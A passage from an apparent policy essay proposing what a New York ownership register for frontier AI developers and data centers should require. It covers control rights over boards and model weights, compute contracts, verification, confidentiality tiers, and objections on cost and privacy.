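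### What a fuller register would include

To identify Anthropic's trust, a beneficial ownership form would have to require developers to name anyone who can appoint, remove or veto directors, however few shares they hold. It should also require developers to state how that right can end and who chooses the people who exercise it. Anthropic's answer would include the trust agreement, and OpenAI would name the OpenAI Foundation.

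The next item is the model itself, because D's current statement does not have to mention W. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, would have required developers of the largest models to report who owned and possessed the weights. A form could require the same information, along with the names of anyone licensed to retrain the model or take it out of service.

Contracts for computing power can matter as much as shares. Google's ties to Anthropic include chips and a rent guarantee as well as shares. An ownership list would show only the shares, and might omit even those after the stock market listing. The office could require developers to name every supplier of more than a tenth of their computing power, along with the owner of the chips.

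The form needs to list a lender only if the lender can seize the chips or the weights, or can veto a sale of the company. A list of every bank that has lent D money would make the few important names hard to find, and DIGIT could not read it all.

Much of this needs no new law, because the New York State Senate's text of the Act lets the office consider extra reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency. A developer might challenge a form that went far beyond ownership, and the office would have to show how information about lenders or chip contracts bears on safety. That connection would be easiest to show for information about who has the right to take control of a model.

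Checking the answers would cost little because there would be so few filers. A senior officer could sign the statement under penalty of perjury and attach the share register and any voting agreements. The law would need to require investors to answer the developer's questions, as Britain does, because the developer cannot force a fund to name its backers. If an investor still refused, the law could suspend its votes. Banks and cloud companies could report mismatches with their own records, as banks do in the EU.

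New York already has a precedent for a more demanding form in the licensing of money transmitters. According to GAO, most states license them through a shared system that requires the full name, date of birth and identification number of every direct owner of 10% or more, every executive officer and every controlling person. It would be odd to require less of companies that train frontier AI models.

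### Confidentiality

A register can give different readers different levels of access. The public could see the names of filers, their ultimate parents and anyone who controls the board. The regulator could see everything else, including contracts. Journalists and researchers could apply for more, as they can in the EU. According to Cogency Global's *New York’s LLC Transparency Act Part II*, New York keeps its LLC filings in a database open only to law enforcement and other agencies in certain circumstances. If a register of frontier developers were fully closed, the regulator would lose the help of outsiders such as reporters, who traced the owners of several chip buyers before any agency acted publicly.

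Other states may also need ownership information, but California's law does not require an ownership statement. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. States could share ownership statements through the same platform, so a developer would need to file only once.

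### Registering developers and data centers

Existing and proposed schemes for registering AI developers mostly concern models, and ownership is a minor matter in all of them. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold for systemic risk, and the Commission must publish a list of such models. In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry of large models, with confidential disclosure to the government. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed the same year that developers of sophisticated general-purpose models register with an independent licensing body. A legislature that adopted such a scheme could add New York's ownership questions to the registration form.

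Extending the rule to data centers would bring in V and C, which New York's law leaves out. The 2023 executive order would also have required anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The EU already collects data on the energy use of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, and operators must name both the owner and the operator. The purpose is to save electricity, but the scheme shows that the names of owners and operators are easy to collect.

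For AI, the operator should file, because it knows the site and its customers. Its statement would name the owner of the building, the owner of the chips, the beneficial owners of both, and any tenant using more than a set amount of computing power. C would name V, and V would name P and the outside investor. If the investor were a fund, V would also have to identify whoever controlled the fund. Existing federal filings would not always help, since the adviser to a private fund reports its own owners to the SEC but not the fund's investors.

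### Objections

The Treasury cited cost when it exempted American companies, and Hochul cited it when she issued her veto. FinCEN estimated in 2022 that an initial report would cost about $85 for a company with a simple structure and about $2,600 for one with a complicated structure, which added up to billions of dollars across 32.6 million companies. An AI laboratory with $500 million in revenue can afford a week of legal work, and a rule limited to laboratories that large would cover very few companies. Cost would be a much stronger objection if the rule covered every company that adapts a published model or runs a small data center, so a high threshold is worth keeping even though it exempts small developers.

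Privacy is a more serious objection. The Court of Justice objected to letting any member of the public look up any owner, and the same worry applies to a person with a large stake in an AI laboratory, who may attract thieves, extortionists and foreign intelligence services. But most people on the EU registers were from families that owned small businesses, whereas someone who can choose the directors of a frontier developer has power over many other people. That power is a better reason for disclosure than owning shares. The public version of the register can omit home addresses, dates of birth and the names of passive investors.

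Some also doubt that New York will learn anything, because frontier developers are famous, and they are largely right about Alphabet and Meta. Those companies' yearly SEC filings already show the founders' votes more clearly than section 1428 would, and the state could simply accept a copy. The state would probably learn more about private laboratories, whose investors the public knows mainly from press reports. It would learn more still about the companies around a laboratory, such as the lenders who can take D's chips, whom few people could name.

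The next important developer may be a little-known two-year-old company whose main backer is a foreign state fund. It would have to file in New York only once its group had passed the revenue threshold, so the state might not learn who owned it until well after it had released a frontier model. Requiring the ownership statement from every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, would close that gap, and filing would cost little for a company that can pay for 10^26 operations.
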